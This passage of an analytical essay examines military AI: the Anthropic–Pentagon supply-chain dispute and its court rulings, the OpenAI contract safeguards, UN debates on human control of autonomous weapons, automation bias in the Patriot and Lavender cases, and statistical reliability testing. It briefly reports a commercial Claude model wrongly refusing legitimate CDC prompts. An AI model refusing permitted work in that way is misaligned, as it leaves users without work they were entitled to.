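| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

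In California, Judge Rita Lin examined a memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new model before approving it. Lin set the designation aside and ruled that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a key supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

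The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to this concern. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority focused on future versions of Claude, since Anthropic shapes each version through training and the department cannot keep using old ones forever. The majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targeted subversive and deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

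Because the two laws define risk differently, both courts could be right about whether Anthropic met the definition, but they cannot both be right about the department's motive. Michael's friendly email and the threat to compel supply make it hard to believe that officials seriously feared sabotage. The email and the threat are consistent with the D.C. majority's simpler explanation, that the department wanted a supplier who would accept its terms. But that explanation does not account for Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which went far beyond choosing another supplier.

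The September ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to have become public by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law still stands.

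### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified systems just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI says it has three "red lines" for this work, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. However, the contract allows the department to use its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to prohibit the disputed uses even if the government considered them legal, as Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains.

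OpenAI's contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also cites Directive 3000.09, but the blogger drew337494 points out in *Perfectly Transparent* that the directive does not ban such weapons. The clause therefore prohibits little that department policy allows.

The department can also change that policy. OpenAI's national security lead said the company meant the law as it stood when the contract was signed, but Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that contracts do not usually work that way. The question became more pressing in June 2026, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

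OpenAI relies heavily on technical safeguards. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps its staff involved. Cloud-only access should prevent the department from putting a model on a munition that has to work without a radio link. But a model in a data centre could still select a target and send its coordinates to a drone. The UN group's definition could treat that combination as an autonomous weapon, because it covers components that operate together. OpenAI would then have to rely on its software or staff to detect such use.

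Those safeguards depend on details that outsiders rarely see. The Intercept (2026) obtained a department document that asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it should seldom decline a request. OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it.

Google's terms are harder to assess. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, the company pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. That July, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The contracts covered prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". By September 2026, the only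 contract for classified work that the government had released was OpenAI's. Hegseth's January order covers all AI contracts, so Google has presumably accepted "any lawful use", but the released documents do not show whether it obtained safeguards like OpenAI's.

### What a contract clause can enforce

A clause that prohibits autonomous weapons creates a legal duty for the customer. It gives a government lawyer a reason to stop a project and lets the supplier sue or withdraw if officials break the agreement. The government also has to ask the supplier before removing the limit. The public learned about this dispute because the department asked and Anthropic refused.

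However, a supplier cannot enforce a clause against violations it doesn't know about. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Asking how its technology was being used was also risky for the company. Media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the technology's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Michael still cited the episode as one reason for the designation.

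A company can stop some prohibited uses before they happen by training its model to refuse certain requests or by adding filters that block them. But models sometimes refuse legitimate requests, and a wrongful refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

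The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes technical limits legally risky, because the court treated a company's ability to train a model against the department's desired uses as a security risk. A supplier is presumably safer if the department has agreed to the limits, as it did with OpenAI's safeguards. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

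One company's clause also does not bind its competitors. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the department's classified work on Anthropic's models had already moved to other suppliers, and that he expected to finish the move by the end of that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic could keep its own models out of autonomous weapons, but it could not make the armed forces wait until such weapons were reliable. That would take a law, or a rule that the department imposed on itself.

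### Why "reliable enough" needs a threshold

Amodei didn't say in his statement how reliable a model would have to be before it could be used in a weapon. Suppose one model mistakes a civilian truck for a rocket launcher one time in fifty, and its successor does so one time in a thousand. Two readers could agree with everything Amodei wrote and still disagree about whether the successor was ready or still far too dangerous. Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, in April 2026, less than six weeks after the statement, and outsiders could not tell from the statement whether the same objection applied to it.

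Without a stated reliability threshold, this position can turn into either of the positions it is meant to avoid. It becomes a permanent ban if its supporters demand more each time the technology improves, or permission if they relax their demands whenever an army is in a hurry or a company needs the revenue. The Pentagon's directive sets no acceptable error rate, so its standard can shift in similar ways.

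Arkin's standard is more definite because it compares robots with human soldiers, but it leaves open which soldiers and which tasks. A robot might identify tanks better than a tired conscript and still be worse than a trained crew at noticing that someone is surrendering. A usable threshold would have to specify the task, the conditions, the acceptable rate for each kind of error and who checks the results. If Anthropic had published one, the department could have disputed it or tried to meet it. It would also have been easier to judge whether the company was making an engineering decision, as Amodei said, or claiming a veto, as Hegseth alleged.

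## What human control requires and whether supervision delivers it

All sides of the treaty debate want humans to keep some role in decisions to use force. They disagree about how much a person must know, when that person must decide, and whether anyone must still be watching when the weapon strikes.

A hypothetical drone swarm illustrates these disagreements. A commander expects enemy armoured vehicles to cross an area of farmland, but does not know which ones or exactly when. Twenty armed drones search a five-by-four-kilometre rectangle for one hour. They share camera images, compare each vehicle with a target profile, divide the matches among themselves and dive at them. Nobody approves the individual strikes, but one officer follows the drones on a screen and can recall them.

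### Article 36's proposal of 2013

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013, in a paper on British policy. Ministers had promised that people would always control British weapons, but had not explained what counted as control. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" because a person can take part in an attack without controlling anything important, as when an operator fires whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about the target.

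In its papers that year, the organisation asked for three things in each attack. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why a particular object has been identified as a target. A person must start the attack by a deliberate act. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

The swarm's commander could meet the requirement for a deliberate act by ordering the launch. The requirement for information is much harder to meet, because at launch nobody knows which vehicles the drones will find or what will be next to them.

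Much then depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole hour is a single attack, one well-informed decision might cover it, but if every dive is an attack, the swarm fails the test on all twenty. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 in 2016, added that human judgement must be timely and that people should be able to intervene in time. This makes it hard to treat a long search as one attack, although Roff and Moyes don't specify how long is too long.

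Australia told the GGE in March 2025 that the phrase was "vague and subject to differing interpretations", according to the United Nations (2025) transcript. Article 36 accepts that the phrase needs more detail. At an online GGE meeting two months later, the organisation described such terms as an "overarching shorthand" for more specific duties, according to Varella's (2025) *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*.

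### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people control what they do if the process that produces their action responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to whole systems of people, machines and organisations, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

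**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a school bus stops beside an armoured vehicle, the commander has a strong reason not to strike. A swarm tracks that reason if it breaks off, but not if it dives anyway because its software takes no account of buses.

**Tracing** requires that the system's acts lead back to at least one person who designed or used it. That person has to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold him or her responsible for those effects.

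A weapon could satisfy both conditions with nobody watching it, or fail both even if an operator approves every shot. This is the account's main advantage over talk of humans "in the loop".

Tracing can fail even when the swarm tracks an important reason. Suppose the swarm reliably breaks off whenever a civilian vehicle comes near. Its engineers understand the software but don't know this stretch of farmland, while the commander knows the farmland well but wrongly believes the drones can recognise a surrendering crew. Tracing fails because nobody understands both the machine and its likely effects here.

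Tracking is difficult partly because people's reasons conflict, and somebody has to decide whose count. The commander wants the vehicles destroyed and the farmers want to be left alone. The law of war settles part of this conflict, but not how much harm to the farmers is excessive. A machine also responds only to proxies for reasons, such as the outline of a bus, so it may track a reason in daylight and lose it in fog. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no figure for how often a system has to get this right, so their conditions are more useful for finding what is wrong with a weapon than for deciding whether it is good enough.

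### What the rival wordings permit

Diplomats have mostly argued over shorter formulas. The table applies three of them to the swarm, on a reasonable reading of each.

| Wording | What it asks for | Could the commander launch the swarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Enough understanding of and influence over each attack | Only if the commander can foresee the likely strikes and someone can intervene in time |
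| Appropriate levels of human judgment (United States) | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise judgement over the use of force | Yes, if the launch is an informed decision; continuous supervision is not always necessary |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (December 2025 UN text) | Both judgement and control, in amounts that depend on the setting | Yes, with limits suited to farmland; in a town they would have to be much tighter |

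The three formulas overlap a good deal. Sweden told the GGE that "context-appropriate" captures both the need for meaningful control and the need to adapt it. The American formula differs mainly in leaving out control, which the United States treats as distinct from judgement.

But governments disagree on what "judgement" and "control" mean. At the May 2025 meeting, Varella records, Britain described judgement as the ability to decide where, when and how to use a weapon, and control as the means of intervening and limiting its effects. South Africa also treated judgement as the higher-level decision, but said that control concerns the direct operation of the weapon, with human oversight throughout the targeting process. The edge of the rectangle therefore counts as a form of control under Britain's definition, but South Africa's would require the officer to oversee the selection of each vehicle,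 which is hardly possible with the swarm.

The United States cited this kind of disagreement as a reason not to combine the two terms in a single standard. It preferred to state the existing legal rules in detail and list measures for following them. Brazil answered that resolving differences of meaning was the delegates' job. Both had a point, and their positions were closer than they sounded, since Brazil also wanted to turn the phrase into practical steps.

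During the final session in 2026, the group changed its wording to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Israel said the earlier word order invited people to read the phrase as requiring ongoing human control over the weapon. Britain added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state uses. Greece accepted the change because the accompanying text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) nevertheless urged states to attach "human" to both "control" and "judgment".

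The new word order matters most when one piece of software supervises another. If a program halts the drones at the edge of the rectangle, a state can more easily call this "control" if the word "human" does not come before it. The loss is small as long as a person has judged that the program works and that the rectangle is in the right place. It becomes serious if states start to treat automatic safeguards as a substitute for that judgement.

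### Whether someone has to decide during the attack

A more important dispute is about timing. The road through the farmland may be empty when the swarm takes off at 2:00 but have a line of refugees on it by 2:40.

Human Rights Watch argued at the May 2025 meeting that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because proportionality depends on circumstances that change quickly. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany thought direct control is not always necessary. France wanted most control to come earlier, when people program the system and set its mission, but it accepted that some situations call for more direct control during use.

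The ICRC takes a position between these. It told the final session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Nobody needs to steer the drones if the commander can keep the refugees out of danger by choosing a closed military zone or a five-minute search, but a person has to watch the road if that is the only way to protect them.

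This seems the most workable of the three positions because it ties the amount of supervision to the danger. Its weakness is that a commander has to predict before launch whether supervision will be necessary.

Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout an operation, because in air defence threats arrive within seconds and no one could intervene meaningfully in that time. The objection holds for a missile heading for a ship, but the drone swarm circles for up to an hour. Even if each dive takes only seconds, the swarm's designers could have the drones wait for an officer's answer before diving. An exception for weapons that have to react within seconds need not cover weapons that are fast only because their users chose to make them so.

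Human Rights Watch made the related point that the value of a switch that stops a weapon depends on how long the operator has to use it. The officer's recall button protects the refugees only if the officer notices them, understands that a drone has targeted a vehicle near them, and presses the button before the drone dives.

### The control measures in the UN text

The December 2025 text of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems listed five kinds of measures that states should use to ensure judgement and control. Some of these measures changed in 2026.

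| December 2025 measure | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command, with due regard for ethics | The group removed the ethics clause on the final day |
| Users limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | A proposal in the final week said that users "can limit" the operation and left out the number of engagements |
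| The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | The text still contained a measure on mission parameters on the last evening |
| People can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself | The July draft kept the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon |
| The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects | The July draft dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature |

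A week after the report was adopted, the chair told the preparatory meeting that it still requires control and human judgement, specifies how people exercise them and includes measures for doing so, according to the United Nations transcript.

Applied to the swarm, the measures would work as follows.

*Assessment by a person.* Before launch, the commander and a legal adviser would establish that the armoured vehicles are lawful targets, find out who lives and works on the farmland, and estimate how much the attack would harm them. In another United Nations transcript, the chair said he wanted the wording on command to cover the personnel who control the system, since they may not belong to the wider chain of command. The officer at the screen could be one of them.

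*Limits on the operation.* The rectangle and the hour already limit where and when the drones can strike. The target profile should contain only the enemy's models of armoured vehicle, because "vehicles" would be far too broad. Limiting the number of engagements is also important. If scouts have counted six enemy vehicles, a limit of six strikes would prevent the other fourteen drones from attacking whatever looks most like a seventh. Without that limit, the only cap on strikes is the size of the swarm. Several delegations asked the chair to put the number of engagements back for this kind of reason.

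Under the mission parameters, the drones may not add trucks to the target list once the armoured vehicles are gone, or follow a target out of the rectangle. They may still divide the targets among themselves. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated hours before the adoption that the measure does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised.

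The word "significantly" leaves a gap. If dust blurs the cameras, the software might lower the match it requires from 95 to 80 per cent. The list of permitted targets would stay the same, but many more tractors could be mistaken for armoured vehicles. Such a change should require a person's approval, and states could agree on that without agreeing on anything else about human control.

The officer's recall button would satisfy the deactivation measure. A timer that disables the drones at 3:00 would also satisfy it under the December wording, which uses "and/or", but the timer would not protect the refugees at 2:40.

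The December text restricts the drones to military objects inside the rectangle, so they could attack an enemy armoured vehicle there but not a farmer's truck that soldiers had borrowed. Without the restriction to military objects, a commander could add borrowed trucks to the profile.

### Obligations or a menu

Used together, these measures would make the swarm considerably safer. Governments disagree on whether its users need all of them.

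The ICRC told the group that every measure is necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It said the measures are already a bare minimum because they set no maximum area or duration. Canada replied that it did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and that states should be able to respond to their particular circumstances. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make essential safeguards optional.

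The draft of 3 September increased this worry. Stop Killer Robots said it could now be read as an "optional menu", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that afternoon. Both the campaign and Sri Lanka objected to the new words "as feasible" in the paragraph on the factors people should consider. Sri Lanka warned that armed forces could then call supervision unfeasible whenever fighting became intense.

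On Canada's reading, the commander could rely on the rectangle and the hour and send the drones without a way to recall them. That might be sensible over empty desert, but over farmland with a public road it would leave nobody able to respond to the refugees. A simple way to reconcile the two sides would be to make all the measures the default and require a commander who omits one to record why.

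The November 2024 draft of the CCW rolling text went further, combining a duty to ensure human control with a prohibition connected to it, according to Minor and Moyes (2025) in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*. The December 2025 draft banned using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, but it no longer had a separate ban on weapons that lack adequate human control. One delegation asked for such a ban at consultations in January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

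Minor and Moyes also raised the problem of automation bias, which none of the five measures solves. They described it as a "completely different issue" from bias in the software, because it can leave people with only nominal control. The officer can have a clear screen, a working button and the legal authority to use it, and still accept whatever the drones propose.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

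The best-documented failures of supervision come from the American Patriot air-defence system during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot tracks objects with radar, classifies them, and recommends firing on them or does so itself. Its crews could stop it from firing.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men on board. An inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence, published the following year, found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification rules were too general for the threat Iraq posed. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's electronic request to identify itself, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the sky.

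The crew had about one minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's course would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers into a ready state. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

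The two deadly errors had different causes. In the Tornado case, people made the decision but relied on a false classification, while in the F/A-18 case they did not realise they were making one. More time would have helped the Tornado's crew. The F/A-18's pilot needed the battery to have a display that made its mode impossible to miss.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance. It reported that coalition aircraft had flown about 4,000 sorties for every enemy missile. At that ratio, if a classifier detects every missile but mistakes just one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, about half of its alarms will be false. A crew told only how rarely the classifier errs will trust an alarm far too much. The board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training.

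People can also err by disregarding a machine that is right, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988. Good supervisors know when the machine is likely to be wrong, since always overriding it would be no safer than never doing so.

### What experiments have found

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had presented the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn tested how people learn to do this. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports their experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, with varying descriptions of how well tested and how confident the adviser was. They could change their answers after receiving the advice.

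People with the least experience of AI tended to be slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias. Among people with more knowledge, reliance levelled off. This suggests that a short course that makes officers comfortable with AI could make them worse supervisors, although the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not test a course.

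Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to a decision to kill. Participants looked at briefly shown images, judged whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

Neither experiment tested trained crews in combat. Soldiers may know their equipment better than the public does, but they are also more tired and more frightened, and they are under orders. There is therefore little reason to assume they would resist bad advice more often.

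A medical trial gives some idea of what training can achieve. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Doctors who saw correct advice from a language model scored about 85 per cent. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent. The errors misled many of these doctors even though they had the relevant expertise, a warning about AI's faults and more than ten minutes per case. An officer with seconds to examine a grainy image of a vehicle is in a much worse position to catch an error.

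### Lavender

The most serious allegations about wartime supervision concern a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into software called Lavender. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war.

According to these officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. The army authorised its use after checking a sample by hand and finding the list about 90 per cent accurate. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

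If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. Checking the target's sex would catch some mistakes, such as a phone that a militant had passed to a female relative, but not a male police officer or aid worker whose pattern of calls resembled a fighter's. The officers would have been in the loop for every strike, but their check could not detect most of the errors that mattered.

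The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The two sides agree that software helped analysts find targets, but they disagree about what the analysts then did, which determines whether human control was real. Six sources describe similar practices, which is substantial evidence, but they are anonymous and their accounts cannot establish what every unit did. The army's description of its rules does not show how long analysts spent on a target when hundreds were waiting. Records of approval times and of the share of targets that analysts rejected would do much to settle the disagreement.

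Armed forces have since used AI-assisted weapons in other wars, including the fighting in Iran and the Gulf in 2026. The same records would show whether people in those operations checked the software's proposals or merely passed them on. A large number of AI-assisted strikes does not by itself prove poor supervision, since a large staff can check many targets carefully.

### Time, workload, training and interfaces

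Giving supervisors more time is the most obvious remedy, but it helps only if they can use that time to get more information. The Interagency Institute told the May 2025 meeting that control is meaningful only if the pace of operations stays within human cognitive limits. Even at a slower pace, an officer who looks at the same blurred image for two minutes may learn nothing new. If the officer can also call up a second camera angle or ask a patrol what it sees, they might discover that what looked like an armoured vehicle is a combine harvester.

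Workload determines how much time each target gets. If the swarm's twenty drones must ask an officer for approval before they dive, and each flags a vehicle every five minutes, the officer receives 240 requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds. If a proper check takes two minutes, handling those requests takes eight officers working without a break. If the check is cut to 20 seconds, two officers are enough. An army that is short of staff will feel pressure to shorten checks every day, so a limit on requests per officer would do more good than a general instruction to be careful.

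The system also needs a default for when officers fall behind. Drones that wait for approval will miss targets if the officer is overworked, while drones that strike unless someone objects will carry out strikes that nobody has examined. Firing by default makes sense for a ship under missile attack, because waiting could kill the crew. Waiting is usually better for a swarm hunting vehicles on farmland, but if an enemy may jam the link to the operator, commanders will have a strong reason to let the drones strike by default.

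Training can prepare people for particular faults in their equipment. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, argued that crews had learned drills for operating the system but too little about when to doubt it. Better training would include situations in which the machine is wrong and others in which it is right but looks wrong. The Pakistani trial suggests that general lessons about AI are not enough.

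Interfaces can make it harder to agree without thinking. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice misled participants more when they saw it before forming their own judgement than afterwards. An interface for the swarm could show the officer the unlabelled image first, ask what it is, and only then reveal the software's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that making people stop and think before accepting advice reduced overreliance more than showing them the AI's explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Officers may well dislike the same designs, so commanders who let them choose an interface for convenience could end up with the least effective one.

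The December 2025 text recommended understandable interfaces, training, and steps to reduce automation bias "as much as possible". These are good recommendations, but a ministry could follow them all without learning whether its supervisors catch mistakes. For example, software might propose 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. If reviewers catch 80 of the errors and never reject a correct target, about 2 per cent of the approved targets are wrong. If they catch only 20, about 8 per cent are wrong, which is close to the 10 per cent error rate without review.

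Armies could test how many targets an officer can really supervise. Airport security services already insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. In exercises, a targeting unit could similarly add civilian vehicles that the software labels as tanks, then count how many its officers reject and measure how that number falls as requests speed up. A commander could use the results to set the swarm's pace.

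## How reliable an autonomous weapon must be

Supervisors miss many of a machine's errors, so the machine's own error rate matters a great deal. Amodei said in February 2026 that AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In September 2026, the UN group deleted the word "reliable" from its text. Neither Anthropic nor the governments in Geneva had said what error rate would be low enough.

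### Reliability, predictability, accuracy and robustness

A weapon can have one of these four properties and lack another, though people often use the words interchangeably. A munition that searches for and attacks rocket launchers illustrates the differences.

An autonomous weapon's reliability is how often it does its job correctly under stated conditions, and a reliability figure means very little without those conditions. For example, a tester might find that a weapon picks out a launcher in 98 of 100 flights in daylight over open fields.

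A weapon's predictability is how well its users can foresee what it will do. A munition that always mistakes combine harvesters for launchers is unreliable on farmland but highly predictable, and a commander can keep it away from farms at harvest time. Another munition might err only once in a thousand times, for reasons nobody can find. It is more reliable but less predictable, so commanders don't know where to avoid using it.

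Engineers who work on image recognition use "accuracy" to mean the share of objects that software labels correctly, while gunners use it to mean how close a warhead lands to its aim point. A drone can land within a metre of its aim point and still destroy a bus because its software mistook the bus for a launcher.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, for example when fog comes in or the enemy adopts new camouflage.

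Diplomats had trouble with these terms too. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain told the final GGE session that engineers widely use "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", but that the terms have no distinct legal meaning. It added that traceability generally means being able to reconstruct how a system reached its output, and has little to do with tracing a weapon back to a responsible person. Australia, France and Singapore wanted to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the terms. Singapore pointed out that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard the text required. An earlier version of the rolling text had used such a qualifier, and Human Rights Watch had urged the group to restore it.

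Adding "adequately" is sensible because no weapon is perfectly reliable, but a government that finds "reliable" too vague is unlikely to find "adequately reliable" more precise.

### Why rare targets lead to wrong strikes

A small error rate can still produce more wrong strikes than right ones. Suppose a group of munitions examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. The software recognises 95 per cent of the lawful targets and misreads 1 per cent of everything else as a target. If the munitions strike everything the software identifies as a target, they will strike 95 lawful targets and 99 other objects.

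- They strike 95 of the 100 lawful targets.
- They also strike 1 per cent of the other 9,900 objects, which is 99.

So 99 of the 194 strikes, or 51 per cent, are wrong. Yet the software labelled 9,896 of the 10,000 objects correctly, and its manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate.

The result depends heavily on how common lawful targets are. The table uses the same software each time.

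| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 10 | About 10 | About 100 | 91% |

The first row might describe an armoured column on a road that civilians have abandoned, and the last row might describe a search for a few launchers in a busy district. The Patriot crews of 2003 faced odds like those in the last row, with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

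To cut wrong strikes to 5 per cent of the total in the 100-target case, the software could misread only five of the 9,900 other objects, or about one in 2,000. Its error rate on those objects would have to be a twentieth of what it was before.

The example is simplified. Some of the 99 wrongly struck objects would be boulders or empty sheds, and a munition that scans an object several times before diving may correct an initial error. Still, nobody can judge an error rate without knowing what else is in the area.

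### How many trials a threshold requires

A government that sets a threshold also has to show that a weapon meets it. Suppose the threshold is an error rate below 1 per cent, and testers will pass the weapon only if it makes no errors at all. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence need enough trials that a weapon exactly at the threshold would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

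*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the error rate. The last row corresponds to the one-in-2,000 standard above. To check it, testers would have to show the software 5,990 different objects that are not lawful targets, such as tractors, buses and ambulances, and the software would have to make no mistakes. This is feasible with photographs but very expensive with test flights.

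Small tests prove little about a weapon's reliability. Under the method in *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Finite Samples of Success-Failure Experiments* (2023), three successes in three trials give only about 68 per cent confidence that a system is at least about 68 per cent reliable.

Strict tests also fail many good weapons. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes the consumer's risk, that an insufficiently reliable product passes, from the producer's risk, that a sufficiently reliable one fails. A munition with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Allowing one error in 473 trials instead would raise its chance of passing to about 32 per cent. To pass good weapons dependably, a ministry has to fund much longer tests or demand weapons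 far better than the threshold.

A manufacturer whose weapon fails a test will be tempted to try again. If a munition's error rate is exactly 1 per cent, it has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test once. If the manufacturer runs the test five times without changing the weapon, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 23 per cent. Reviewers therefore need to see the failed tests as well as the successful one.

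Small differences require even more testing to detect. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a rate of 45 per cent from one of 46 per cent would take about 22,942 trials on average, under its own demanding limits on both kinds of mistake. The test it examines was allocated only 40. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials. A contract that promised a one-point improvement in target recognition could therefore be almost impossible to enforce.

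### Why test results may not hold in war

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the weapon will face. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which discusses the kind of statistical testing some nuclear systems undergo, distinguishes the fact that a system passed *N* tests from the conclusion that it is reliable. The conclusion also requires evidence that the statistical model fits the system and that testers applied it correctly. There are good reasons to doubt that the model fits a weapon used in war.

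An autonomous weapon's reliability depends partly on the conditions in which it operates. Software trained on pictures of summer fields may do badly when snow covers the vehicles. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that target recognition works well in controlled environments but loses precision in combat. Fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken optical and infrared sensors, and dense towns confuse both algorithms and trained operators.

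Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining their software on new footage. This keeps the software useful, but each new version is, for statistical purposes, a new weapon. A team that updated its software every week and wanted to rule out an error rate of 0.1 per cent each time would need about 428 independent trials a day. It could quickly test each new version on old images, but engineers who do this often end up tuning the software to those images. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites a US defence study that called conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". A weapon that kept learning after launch would be even harder to test, because it could change between the test and the strike.

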